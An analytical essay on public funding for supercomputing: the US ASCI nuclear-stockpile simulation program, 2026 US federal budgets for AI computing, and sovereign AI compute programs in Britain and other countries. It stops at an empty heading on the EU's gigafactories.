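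Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, must tell the president whether the country's nuclear weapons are still safe and reliable. Clinton made this a formal requirement in 1995, and Congress wrote it into law in 2002. The laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which planned to replace nuclear tests with closer inspection of the weapons, laboratory experiments and computer simulation, an effort it called stockpile stewardship. The simulation part, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), began in fiscal year 1996.

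### A target of 100 teraflops

The laboratories had used computers since ENIAC's hydrogen bomb calculation, but their models were fairly simple. The main parts of a weapon are highly symmetrical, so a model in one or two dimensions described them well enough. Designers could also leave out some of the physics and adjust the model to match test results.

Aging makes these shortcuts unreliable. A crack on one side of a part destroys the symmetry, and an adjustment that worked for a new weapon may be wrong for an old one. Replacement parts cause the same problem, because the factories can no longer make some of them exactly as before.

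In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate an aging weapon. They started from a two-dimensional simulation of a weapon's first stage on a Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the time. Larzelere (2009), in *Delivering Insight*, a history that Livermore commissioned from one of ASCI's early leaders, reproduces their calculation:

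| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing two-dimensional simulation | – | 500 hours on one Cray |
| Add the third dimension | × 1,000 | 500,000 hours |
| Add more complete physics | × 100 | 50 million hours |
| Finish in 100 hours | ÷ 100 | 500,000 Crays |
| Convert to speed | × 333 million operations per second | 167 trillion operations per second |

ASCI set its target at 100 trillion operations per second, or 100 teraflops, because it expected programmers to find more efficient methods. Christensen and McMillan predicted that at this speed scientists could tell whether a strange result came from the physics or from errors in the arithmetic.

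The calculation was rough. It assumed a run of 100 hours, about four days, so that an analyst would still remember what the simulation was for. The physics factor was a guess, and the GAO later reported it as 100,000, which would have required a computer a thousand times as fast. The calculation also used the Cray's peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003), a study by JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, reported that programs on ASCI's machines reached only 0.5% to 15% of peak speed. Still, the department could put 100 teraflops in a contract as a measurable target, unlike the "machine intelligence" that DARPA had pursued through the 1980s.

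### Deadline and budget

Livermore's fastest computer in 1994 ran at 0.0137 teraflops, and the target was about 7,300 times as fast. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would be only about 100 times as fast after ten years.

The department wanted the new computer by 2004. By then half of the weapons would be older than their designers had intended, according to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998). About half of the staff with first-hand test experience would also have left, according to the National Academies, and the laboratories needed these people to judge whether the simulations agreed with the old test data. Victor Reis, who ran the department's weapons programs, told a workshop in September 1994 that without adequate simulations in ten years the country would have to go back to testing, which would probably be impossible. Although the year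 was partly arbitrary, since the other half of the experienced staff would still be there, nobody could postpone the retirements.

Clinton requested $45 million for ASCI's first year, in a budget that proposed ending 130 other programs. Some Republicans in Congress were trying to abolish the Energy Department. Congress nevertheless gave ASCI $85 million, and for several years it continued to provide more than the president requested. ASCI's budget reached $747 million in 2001.

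In 1999 the department expected to spend $5.2 billion through fiscal year 2004. It planned to spend most of that, $3.9 billion, on software and supporting technology, such as networks and data storage, and $776 million, or 15%, on computers.

### Paying companies to build bigger machines

ASCI needed computers that nobody sold, and the industry that would have to build them was in trouble. Nine computer companies presented papers at the 1994 workshop. By the following March, nearly all of them had closed, were in financial difficulty or earned most of their revenue from other products. Supercomputer makers had designed their machines for the government, so they had few other buyers when defense spending fell.

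ASCI therefore asked companies to extend technology they could also sell elsewhere. Its first machine, ASCI Red, used 9,216 Intel Pentium Pro processors, the same kind used in desktop computers, but Intel had to develop the network that connected them. The contract required Intel to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specifications. Red passed one teraflop in December 1996, although many computer scientists had not expected any machine to do so before 2000. Intel left the supercomputer business within a year because it was competing with companies that bought its processors.

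For the next machines, the department set a few firm requirements and a longer list of targets that bidders could trade against cost. It also asked for a small early version so that programmers could start before the full machine arrived. ASCI had money for one computer but bought two, from IBM and Silicon Graphics, for almost $220 million together. The official reason was that Los Alamos and Livermore could not yet share a machine securely over a long distance. Buying two also meant that the department did not have to choose between the two rival laboratories, both of which had been upset when Sandia got ASCI Red.

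| Machine | Laboratory | Builder | In use | Peak speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | Intel | 1997 | 1.8 |
| Blue Pacific | Livermore | IBM | 1999 | about 3 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | Silicon Graphics | 1999 | about 3 |
| White | Livermore | IBM | 2000 | 12.3 |
| Q | Los Alamos | Compaq | by 2003 | 20 |
| Purple | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 100 |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 360 |

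A separate program, PathForward, paid companies to develop components that would otherwise not have been ready in time, such as faster connections between processors. One result was Lustre, a file system that keeps track of files spread across thousands of disks. It later became the most common file system at major computer centers, according to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023).

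ASCI took on part of the risk of failure by paying for development and allowing changes along the way, whereas an advance purchase commitment would have left all the risk with the companies. The $290 million contract for Purple and BlueGene/L let both sides renegotiate the schedule and price, and either could withdraw without a heavy penalty if they failed to agree.

ASCI also avoided the main difficulty of the Pentagon's VHSIC program, which had tried to develop chips for weapons managers who did not want them. ASCI's own scientists were waiting to use what it developed. It bought too few processors to influence their design, so it mostly used processors that companies already made. It spent its development money on ways to connect them, a technology with very few other customers.

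The approach had technical drawbacks. Blue Mountain was bought so that scientists could use the whole machine for one problem, but the GAO reported in 1999 that it often failed when they tried.

### The Earth Simulator

In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator became the fastest computer in the world. NEC built it, with large research subsidies from the Japanese government, to model climate, weather and earthquakes. It reportedly cost $350 million, and its peak speed was 40 teraflops, twice that of Q. The machine also challenged ASCI's approach, because NEC had used expensive high-performance components that reduced the time the processors spent waiting for data.

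By Schwitters and colleagues' figures, ASCI's spending on large machines fell from an average of $94 million a year in 2000–2002 to $51 million in 2003. It should have risen if rivalry had been driving the program. The 100-teraflop target dated from 1994, and Livermore and IBM had signed a research contract for BlueGene/L in November 2001, so the machines that overtook the Earth Simulator were not a response to it. A quarter of BlueGene/L was enough to take first place in 2004. The Department of Energy's official record now correctly credits the machine with helping the United States win back the lead from Japan, but the department did not order it for that reason.

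Rivalry probably mattered more for civilian science. In 2004 the department chose Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to host a new series of leading supercomputers open to outside researchers.

### Exascale

The department's next major goal was exascale computing, a speed of at least a million teraflops, or 10,000 times the original ASCI target. In 2019 it announced contracts of about $600 million each for Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore, and one of about $500 million for Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It again paid companies to develop the necessary technology in advance, as the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes.

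El Capitan is for nuclear weapons work, while Frontier and Aurora serve civilian research, including work on medicine, regional climate and new materials. ASCI's first machines could run only a few large three-dimensional simulations. The department wanted El Capitan to run them routinely, so that researchers could change one assumption at a time and see how much it matters. El Capitan was due in 2023 and became the world's fastest ranked computer in November 2024.

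### Did the laboratories need so much computing?

Some critics suspected that stockpile stewardship was mainly a way to keep the weapons laboratories in business after the Cold War. Reis partly supported this view in a 2005 interview with Larzelere, recalling that his first task had been "to save the Laboratories" and that the test ban had provided the reason. He thought the laboratories needed big experiments and big computing. Christensen had argued similarly in 1992 that a "numerical test site" would help preserve Livermore's unique role in the country. But the laboratories did not all welcome the program. Livermore's director at the time, Bruce Tarter, later said he had been very skeptical of it.

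In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) objected that the department had asked JASON to review stockpile stewardship without asking which projects were essential or worth their cost. He also questioned JASON's independence because its chairman, Sidney Drell, had close ties to the department. In 1998 congressional auditors at the GAO found that the department was using, on average, only 59% of the capacity of its 42 supercomputers, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). The following year the GAO could not determine which of its hundreds of milestones ASCI had met.

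In 2002 a Senate committee wrote that it was "unconvinced" that identified requirements were driving ASCI's computer purchases. It suspected that the motive was simply a desire for bigger and faster computers, and it ordered the study that became *Requirements for ASCI*, according to a JASON briefing (2003).

Schwitters and colleagues replied that scientists were asking for twice as much computing time as ASCI's machines could provide. They saw a high risk in a plan to cut $33 million, or 24%, from the 2004 computer budget and stretch out purchases of new machines. Under this plan, available computing would fall to less than a third of demand by 2005–2008, when the laboratories had to finish refurbishing a major weapon.

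This was a better argument for more computing than for the biggest computers. JASON thought the serious danger was a shortage of computer time for the many ordinary jobs, and that the few simulations that needed a 100-teraflop machine could wait at only moderate risk. It recommended buying more machines for ordinary work as soon as possible, and suggested that the government reconsider some requirements left over from the Cold War, such as how well a warhead should withstand enemy missile defenses. Excess demand is also weak evidence of need when users do not pay for the machines, although JASON thought most of it had sound technical reasons. Drell, whose independence Mello had questioned, contributed to the study.

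The Defense Science Board concluded in 2009 that the program had become essential to keeping the weapons safe and reliable. The Department of Energy reports that simulation allowed the laboratories to combine several versions of the B61 bomb into a new one without a nuclear test. But it is hard to say how much computing this required. The laboratories can compare their simulations with old tests and experiments on individual parts, but they could fully check a prediction about an aged or redesigned weapon only with another nuclear explosion.

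### Why the money continued

ASCI reached its target in 2005, about a year late, and the program continued under a slightly different name. DARPA's seismic research had shrunk once seismologists solved much of the original problem, but the weapons laboratories have to assess aging weapons anew every year. In 2003 JASON predicted a need for 1,000 teraflops within a decade. Los Alamos's Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008, and the National Academies have since concluded that the work will require more computing power than exascale machines provide.

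The deadline explains why Congress increased the budget so quickly in the 1990s, but it cannot explain funding after 2005. The annual duty explains that later funding better, though it did not start the program. Reis and the laboratories were already planning ASCI in 1994, a year before Clinton's order.

Political support for the test ban also depended on stockpile stewardship. When Clinton endorsed the ban, he cited the laboratory directors' assurances that the program could maintain the weapons without tests. Cutting the program later would have given the directors a reason to withdraw those assurances. Kennedy had made a similar bargain with the Joint Chiefs over the 1963 treaty.

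Under American law, the ban on nuclear testing would end if another country tested after September 1996. India and Pakistan both did so in May 1998, but the United States continued to observe the moratorium. ASCI's funding therefore depended on the government choosing both to keep its weapons and not to test them.

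## United States funding for AI computing

The federal government has no single budget for AI computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF) helps university researchers get computer time, the Energy Department runs supercomputers at its laboratories, the Commerce Department subsidizes chip research, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies have their own computers. Officials announced very large sums in 2026, but Congress had not provided most of the money by early December. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, and lawmakers were still working on its defense, energy and science appropriations. The House passed a stopgap bill that funds the government only through December 11, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

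On December 5, 2026, the main items had reached these stages:

| Item | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, pilot | $30 million | Appropriated for 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource, operations center | $35 million over five years | Awarded |
| Genesis Mission, first 278 projects | about $300 million | Recipients selected |
| Genesis Mission, government-wide pledge | more than $5 billion | Announced |
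| Energy Department AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Requested for 2027 |
| Chip research at seven companies | $874 million | Letters of intent |
| Pentagon "AI Arsenal" | $29.5 billion | Requested for 2027 |

### Computer time for universities

American universities ran short of supercomputer time in the early 1980s. Most of the machines were at weapons laboratories and other government sites, and some American scientists traveled to West Germany to use American-built Cray computers. In 1982 a panel under the mathematician Peter Lax, sponsored by NSF and the Defense Department, urged the government to give researchers access. NSF first bought time on existing machines. In 1985 and 1986 it set up five centers, in San Diego, Illinois, Cornell, Princeton and Pittsburgh, and connected them with a network that became the backbone of the early internet. NSF paid for access because universities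 could not afford the machines, not because it had a calculation of its own to finish, as the Army had in 1943.

AI chips have created a similar shortage. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, to give researchers computing power, data and AI models, and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden ordered a pilot, which began in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute resources, and researchers apply to use them. The companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026), a news site for federal managers. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation.

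NAIRR's budget is much smaller than the task force wanted. The spending package Congress negotiated for fiscal year 2026 included $30 million for the pilot (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The task force's estimate works out to about $430 million a year, or 14 times as much. NSF could keep about 1,100 AI chips running for a year if it spent the whole $30 million renting them at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. The companies' donations add to this, but the companies decide what to donate.

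The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent. In September it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the five original centers, to run a NAIRR operations center, according to the San Diego center's own account (Bruch, 2026). The operations center's staff will run the website where researchers apply for computer time, coordinate the partners and train users. The award does not pay for research or new equipment, according to the grant-listing site GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR still has no secure funding for the computers themselves.

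The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) also has no law establishing it. Senators from both parties reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2026 to provide one. Todd Young, a Republican, spoke of competition with China, while Cory Booker, a Democrat, did not want a few large companies to shape AI research alone, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The House Science Committee took up the House version in June. By mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee approved that summer had reached the House floor, though one of their main sponsors hoped for a combined vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The act would authorize NAIRR but not fund it, so NSF would still need an appropriation every year. It would make NAIRR harder for a president to abolish. President Trump revoked the Biden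 order that created the NAIRR pilot, and the pilot survived only because his administration chose to keep it.

NSF itself faces much larger cuts. For fiscal year 2027, Trump requested $3.96 billion for the agency, 55% less than the $8.75 billion Congress provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF estimated that it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. The request still included $81.5 million, almost half of NSF's proposed construction budget, to continue building a large computing facility led by the University of Texas at Austin.

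### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has a much bigger program, the Genesis Mission. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into a single platform for AI research. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Unlike ASCI's target for computing speed, this goal has no agreed measure, so it will be hard to tell whether Genesis has succeeded.

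Darío Gil, who leads the mission, describes it as a race with China. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gil said at an event in April 2026 that Congress had supported the mission well but more money was needed. He also pointed to a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. Some of the work serves a specific agency. The nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, want AI to speed up testing of new materials and to trace nuclear debris to its source. But the 18 challenges that the White House listed in July also include childhood cancer, bridges and the analysis of old space data.

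The Department of Energy committed more than $320 million to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories in December 2025 and invited applications for another $293 million in March 2026, according to the trade publication GovCon Wire. Most of this money came from the department's regular budget, including funds for work its Office of Science was already supporting, and from money that laboratories can spend at their own discretion, according to IFP, a think tank. A 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for preparing scientific data and $115 million for AI at the department's nuclear weapons agency.

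In July the department selected 278 projects to share about $300 million. One of them, on AI and nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years. The others will average less than $1 million each, enough for a research team but not for a large computer.

At the same time the White House announced a far larger figure. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, consisting of research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities. It gives no breakdown. Officials at the launch named a few sources, which the American Institute of Physics listed in its newsletter, AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026):

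- more than $250 million from the Energy Department, for the research awards
- more than $200 million from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2026
- more than $1.3 billion from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2027
- more than $100 million from NASA over several years

These add up to about $1.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3 billion without a named source. Pentagon money for 2027 makes up 70% of the $1.85 billion, and Congress has not yet appropriated it. Little of the $5 billion seems to be additional research funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

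The Department of Energy (2026) separately announced more than $800 million in commitments from companies and other partners. Some of these are services instead of cash. Google committed $40 million in cloud credits and use of its AI models, and IBM up to $50 million in access to quantum computers. Companies can set their own prices for such services, which may cost them much less to provide.

### New machines at the laboratories

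Companies are also contributing to the department's new supercomputers. A March schedule from the Department of Energy (2026) includes Lux, a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. The department has said Solstice, at Argonne, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. The schedule also lists Discovery at Oak Ridge and Doudna at Lawrence Berkeley, which will succeed older machines.

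In the 1990s the Department of Energy had to pay companies to develop computers that nobody sold. AI companies now build such machines for themselves, and the department can bargain for a share. Under the plan it announced with AMD in October 2025 for two computers, Lux and Discovery, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would use them. This gets the laboratories a computer sooner than a series of annual appropriations would. In return, the laboratories give up some of the computing time and depend on companies continuing to find the arrangement worthwhile.

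The administration's 2027 budget request also includes $1.2 billion to buy AI supercomputers, which a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would manage, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. The same request would cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion. That cut of about $1.1 billion is nearly as much as the supercomputers would cost, so the department would mostly be shifting money from general research to AI computing rather than expanding its science budget.

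Congress may not agree. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Neither that draft nor the House's version had become law.

### Chip research and its bottlenecks

An AI chip often spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose a model consists of 100 billion one-byte numbers, and the chip has to read all of them from memory to produce each word of an answer. If the memory delivers 5 trillion bytes per second, each reading takes a fiftieth of a second, so the chip can write at most 50 words per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. The chip can use each reading to serve many users at once, but the largest models are spread over many chips, which also have to exchange data with one another.

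In July 2026 the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million for research under the CHIPS and Science Act. Most of the money is for moving and storing data:

| Company | Maximum award | Technology | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links built in next to AI processors | Speed and energy use of connections between chips |
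| Kepler | $245 million | A new kind of three-dimensional memory | Memory |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Stacking several chips and joining them with thousands of wires | Packaging |
| Extropic | $75 million | Processors that use random heat fluctuations to calculate | Energy per calculation |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers that weaken signals less | Materials for connections and packaging |
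| Aeluma | $30 million | A base for lasers and light detectors that avoids indium phosphide | Materials for optical links |

The remaining $34 million is for Obsidia, which is developing ways to detect counterfeit chips. Optical links account for $330 million of the total, including the money for Aeluma's material. Extropic, which gets 9% of the money, is the only recipient trying to change how a chip calculates.

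The case for public funding is less clear, because AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and would buy faster memory and better connections. The department expects its money to speed up GlobalFoundries' optical work in the United States by two to three years, which suggests that somebody would have done the work eventually. The case for a subsidy is stronger for Extropic, because its processors would need new programming methods as well as new hardware, and a competitor could learn from its mistakes for free.

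A company that solves one of these problems should have plenty of customers, unlike the developers of VHSIC's chips. Each new award also supports one company's own product rather than shared research like Sematech's.

None of the companies had a final award when the department announced the letters.

### The government as shareholder

Each of the seven companies must give the government a non-controlling minority stake in exchange for the money. The Commerce Department says this will improve the return to taxpayers. A stake gives the public some of the gain if the company succeeds, whereas a research grant leaves the profits to the company's owners.

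The largest precedent is the government's 2025 purchase of a stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that had not yet been paid out and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. The shares partly replaced other protections for taxpayers, because the deal ended the government's right to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits under certain conditions.

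Owning shares also gives the government a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department enforces export controls, which can reduce a chip company's sales, and will now hold stakes in companies those controls affect. It may also be tempted to give a struggling company more money to protect its investment, which would add to the political pressures that Cohen and Noll described.

### Military and intelligence computing

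The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for 2027 to fund what it calls the AI Arsenal, a set of government-owned data centers filled with AI chips and secure enough for highly classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. That is far more than anything in the civilian budgets, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend as much in about two weeks.

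The military plans to use AI for battle management, detecting threats and managing supplies. Its AI chips are now in what the budget request calls "scattered clusters," and officials argue that buying for the whole department will get better prices. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* also cites a security reason to own the machines, the concern that commercial cloud services could expose data or fail when the military needs them. These needs are plausible, but the budget documents mention the AI Arsenal only briefly, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the planned tasks require $29.5 billion of computing or a tenth as much. ASCI's planners, by contrast, published a calculation that critics could check.

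The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The $4.2 billion in Defence Blog's report may be part of the larger request, so adding the two could count it twice. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The difference may include a new National Security Investment Fund, which the administration wanted to pay for with the same money.

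This money was in doubt by December. The administration had put the $46 billion into a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget bills by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called this "risky and uncoordinated." The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defense bill. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for missile defense. If both sums came from the $69 billion, as the summary implies, at most $19 billion was left for everything else, which is less than the AI Arsenal would cost.

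Republicans then lost both houses of Congress in the November elections. On December 5 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the package would probably not pass and said the administration was looking at "different vehicles," according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Unless it finds one, the largest public request for AI computing in American history may produce very little funding.

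The US government publishes its total intelligence spending but not how much of it goes to computers. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, both belong to the federal program that coordinates computing research, but neither has a line in the budget tables of the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The tables also show no spending on computing infrastructure by the nuclear weapons agency, although it owns the El Capitan supercomputer. Public figures therefore understate government spending on computing for national security by an amount that people outside the government cannot determine.

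### Growth since 2024

If operational need drives public spending, agencies with their own missions should do better than NSF, which mainly supports other people's research. The council's tables allow a rough comparison, but they cover only research and development, so they omit most military purchases. They also exclude the CHIPS Act awards. DARPA's electronics research is the closest substitute for chip spending.

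| Stream and measure | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | Change, 2024–2025 | 2026, requested | Request compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities: NSF computing infrastructure | $235 million | $207 million | −12% | $40 million | −83% |
| Energy laboratories: computing infrastructure | $755 million | $772 million | +2% | $745 million | −1% |
| Chips: DARPA electronics research | $677 million | $731 million | +8% | $1,001 million | +48% |
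| Defense: computing infrastructure, excluding DARPA | $275 million | $268 million | −3% | $297 million | +8% |

The president's request fits the theory well. He proposed to protect funding for computing at the Energy Department and increase it at the Pentagon, while cutting NSF's by more than four-fifths. NSF's main budget line for AI research would have fallen by only a quarter, so the administration seems to have objected more to paying for universities' computers than to academic AI research. The administration wanted to expand only one of the program's 12 categories, electronics.

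The president asked for a 57% cut to NSF's budget for 2026, but Congress cut it by only 3% from the year before, to about $8.8 billion, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported. The council notes that actual spending in areas such as computing tends to exceed what the president requests. The figures for 2024 and 2025 show a much smaller gap between agencies. NSF's computing funding fell by 12%, but the Pentagon's fell too, and the Energy Department's increase was probably less than inflation.

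The president's request favored national security and competition with China over other agency missions. It proposed cutting spending on computing infrastructure from 2024 levels by 42% at the National Institutes of Health, 45% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and 67% at NASA. NOAA includes the National Weather Service, which has needed computers for its daily forecasts since the 1950s. If the administration had funded computing according to operational need, it would have had little reason to cut NOAA's computing so deeply.

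Large requests from powerful agencies do not always succeed either. According to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*, a House committee in 2026 approved $27 billion for the nuclear weapons agency, $1.67 billion more than the year before but almost $6 billion less than the president wanted. Most of the Pentagon's $29.5 billion was still a proposal when Congress had already provided NAIRR's $30 million.

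The division between universities and mission agencies is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Frontier and Aurora, the Energy Department's largest civilian supercomputers, are open to outside scientists, and 142 universities are taking part in the first Genesis projects. If NSF's centers shrink, some academic researchers will be able to move their work to the department's machines, but they will have to compete with its own scientists for time.

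## National AI computing programs in other countries

Unlike other governments, the United States can assume that the companies that design most AI chips, and those that run the biggest data centers, are subject to its laws. Many other governments now want sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity that they control, or can count on using, without another state's consent. Some of their supercomputers are already in use, while other projects have not passed the bidding stage. The years in the table show when governments announced the funding.

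| Place | Public money | Form of support | AI chips | Main stated reason | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £261 million for two machines; £750 million for a third (2026) | Supercomputers, free for approved projects | About 5,400 from Nvidia at Bristol; AMD chips at Cambridge | Research and a domestic chip industry | Two running, third due in 2030 |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion (2026) | Buying time at privately built sites | At least 600,000 | Strategic autonomy | Open for bids |
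| China | 344 billion yuan chip fund (2024), plus local vouchers | Investment, state data centers, cheaper rental | Increasingly Chinese | Self-reliance under export controls | Running |
| India | About $600 million (2024) | Cheaper rental from private companies | More than 38,000 by late 2025 | Access for start-ups and researchers | Running |
| Canada | C$2 billion (2024) | A public supercomputer, aid to data centers, cheaper rental | No published total | Keeping AI companies and data in Canada | First awards made |
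| Japan | Up to ¥72.5 billion (2024) | Subsidies to cloud companies | Mostly Nvidia | Economic security | Awarded |
| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won (2025) | State-bought chips that cloud companies run | About 13,000 from Nvidia | Becoming a leading AI power | Contracted |

### Three kinds of dependence

A country can depend on foreigners for AI computing because the data center is abroad, a foreign company operates it, or a foreign company makes the chips. Location determines which country's courts have jurisdiction over the equipment and whose electricity it uses. The operator decides who gets an account and can close accounts, and an American operator has to obey orders from American authorities even at a site in Europe. A chip company has less control over chips it has already delivered, but its government can block further sales. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study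 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that Nvidia's customers also need its CUDA software. Changing suppliers can therefore mean rewriting programs.

Most programs deal with the first kind of dependence and leave the third alone:

| Program | Where the computers are | Who operates them | Who designs the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Britain | University of Bristol | Nvidia (American) |
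| Zenith | Britain | University of Cambridge | AMD (American) |
| EU gigafactories | European Union | Private consortia | Probably AMD, Nvidia or Qualcomm (all American) |
| Cohere's subsidized data center | Canada | CoreWeave (American) | Nvidia (American) |
| Chinese state data centers | China | Chinese public bodies | Increasingly Chinese companies |

Even the Chinese entry is only partly independent, because chip factories need machines and materials from several countries.

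A fourth kind of dependence, on whoever owns the AI model, is easy to confuse with these. Hazell, who works at the Bristol supercomputing center, writes in *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) that Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer in June 2026, after an American order barred foreign nationals from using them. He calls this episode the entire case for sovereign AI. But a British supercomputer could not have kept those models running, because only Anthropic had them, so Britain would have needed both its own comparable model and somewhere to run it.

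### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives universities, companies and public bodies free time on publicly funded supercomputers. The biggest, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million. The government confirmed the investment in late 2023, and ordinary users started work less than two years later, in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Zenith, a £36 million supercomputer at Cambridge, opened in June 2026. It uses AMD's MI355X chips and is about six times as powerful as the machine it replaced. AIRR's users had not had access to these chips before, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

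In 2024 the British government canceled a previously announced exascale supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million. It has since promised £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Edinburgh machine is separate from AIRR, including the £750 million AIRR machine announced this year.

The UK government wants the AI Research Resource (AIRR) to have twenty times as much capacity by 2030 and intends to rent part of it. A February notice from the science department, *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (DSIT, 2026), describes a planned contract worth about £250 million for one supplier to buy computing time from commercial cloud companies. Renting would let AIRR grow without waiting for construction, but the rented computers would be operated by companies that may well be foreign.

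### Buying chips before they are ready

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on June 8, promises more than £1.1 billion. Two-thirds of that, £750 million, is for the third AIRR supercomputer, which should start work in 2030. The rest is up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund, £120 million for hardware development, £80 million for training and £18 million for research on hardware security.

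The government has set aside £400 million of the £750 million for specialized chips. The first £150 million is an advance purchase commitment for new kinds of inference chips, which run finished models instead of training them. Through this commitment, AIRR can be the first big customer for a start-up with a working prototype. According to the plan, such start-ups struggle to find that customer because data centers prefer established suppliers, and investors hesitate until a start-up has one.

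As with the early microchips, the government's influence depends on its share of sales. Spending Britain's whole £400 million on ordinary Nvidia chips would give it no influence, because the biggest American technology companies together invest that much in a few hours. Spending £150 million on a chip with hardly any customers would give it more. At an assumed £20,000 each, that money would buy 7,500 chips, more than Isambard-AI contains, and the chip's designers would learn how it performs on real work.

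After the government made its commitment, Fractile, a British company developing inference chips, raised £165 million from private investors in May 2026 and more than £500 million in November, at a valuation above £5 billion. The November round alone was more than three times the government's commitment. The company evidently did not need the state's money to survive, but an order could still help it, because a customer that uses a chip every day provides evidence that an investor cannot.

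The plan also does not require the chips to be British. Ministers say they want British designs in the new machine, but Raconteur's *UK AI funding* found no guarantee that it will use them, and noted that foreign companies own several prominent British chip firms. An open competition is more likely to produce a good computer, but less likely to produce the British chip industry used to justify the expense. Officials estimate that 5% of the world market for AI chips would bring in $50 billion a year, though they have not shown how a £150 million order would lead to a share that large.

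The government planned to choose a winner in the summer, but its November announcement about Fractile, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, mentions no award. The state's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank both invested in Fractile, and the fund also owns part of Olix, another likely bidder. Officials will therefore have a conflict of interest when they choose between suppliers, because the state owns shares in some of them. The American government has the same conflict with Intel.

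### The EU's gigafactories

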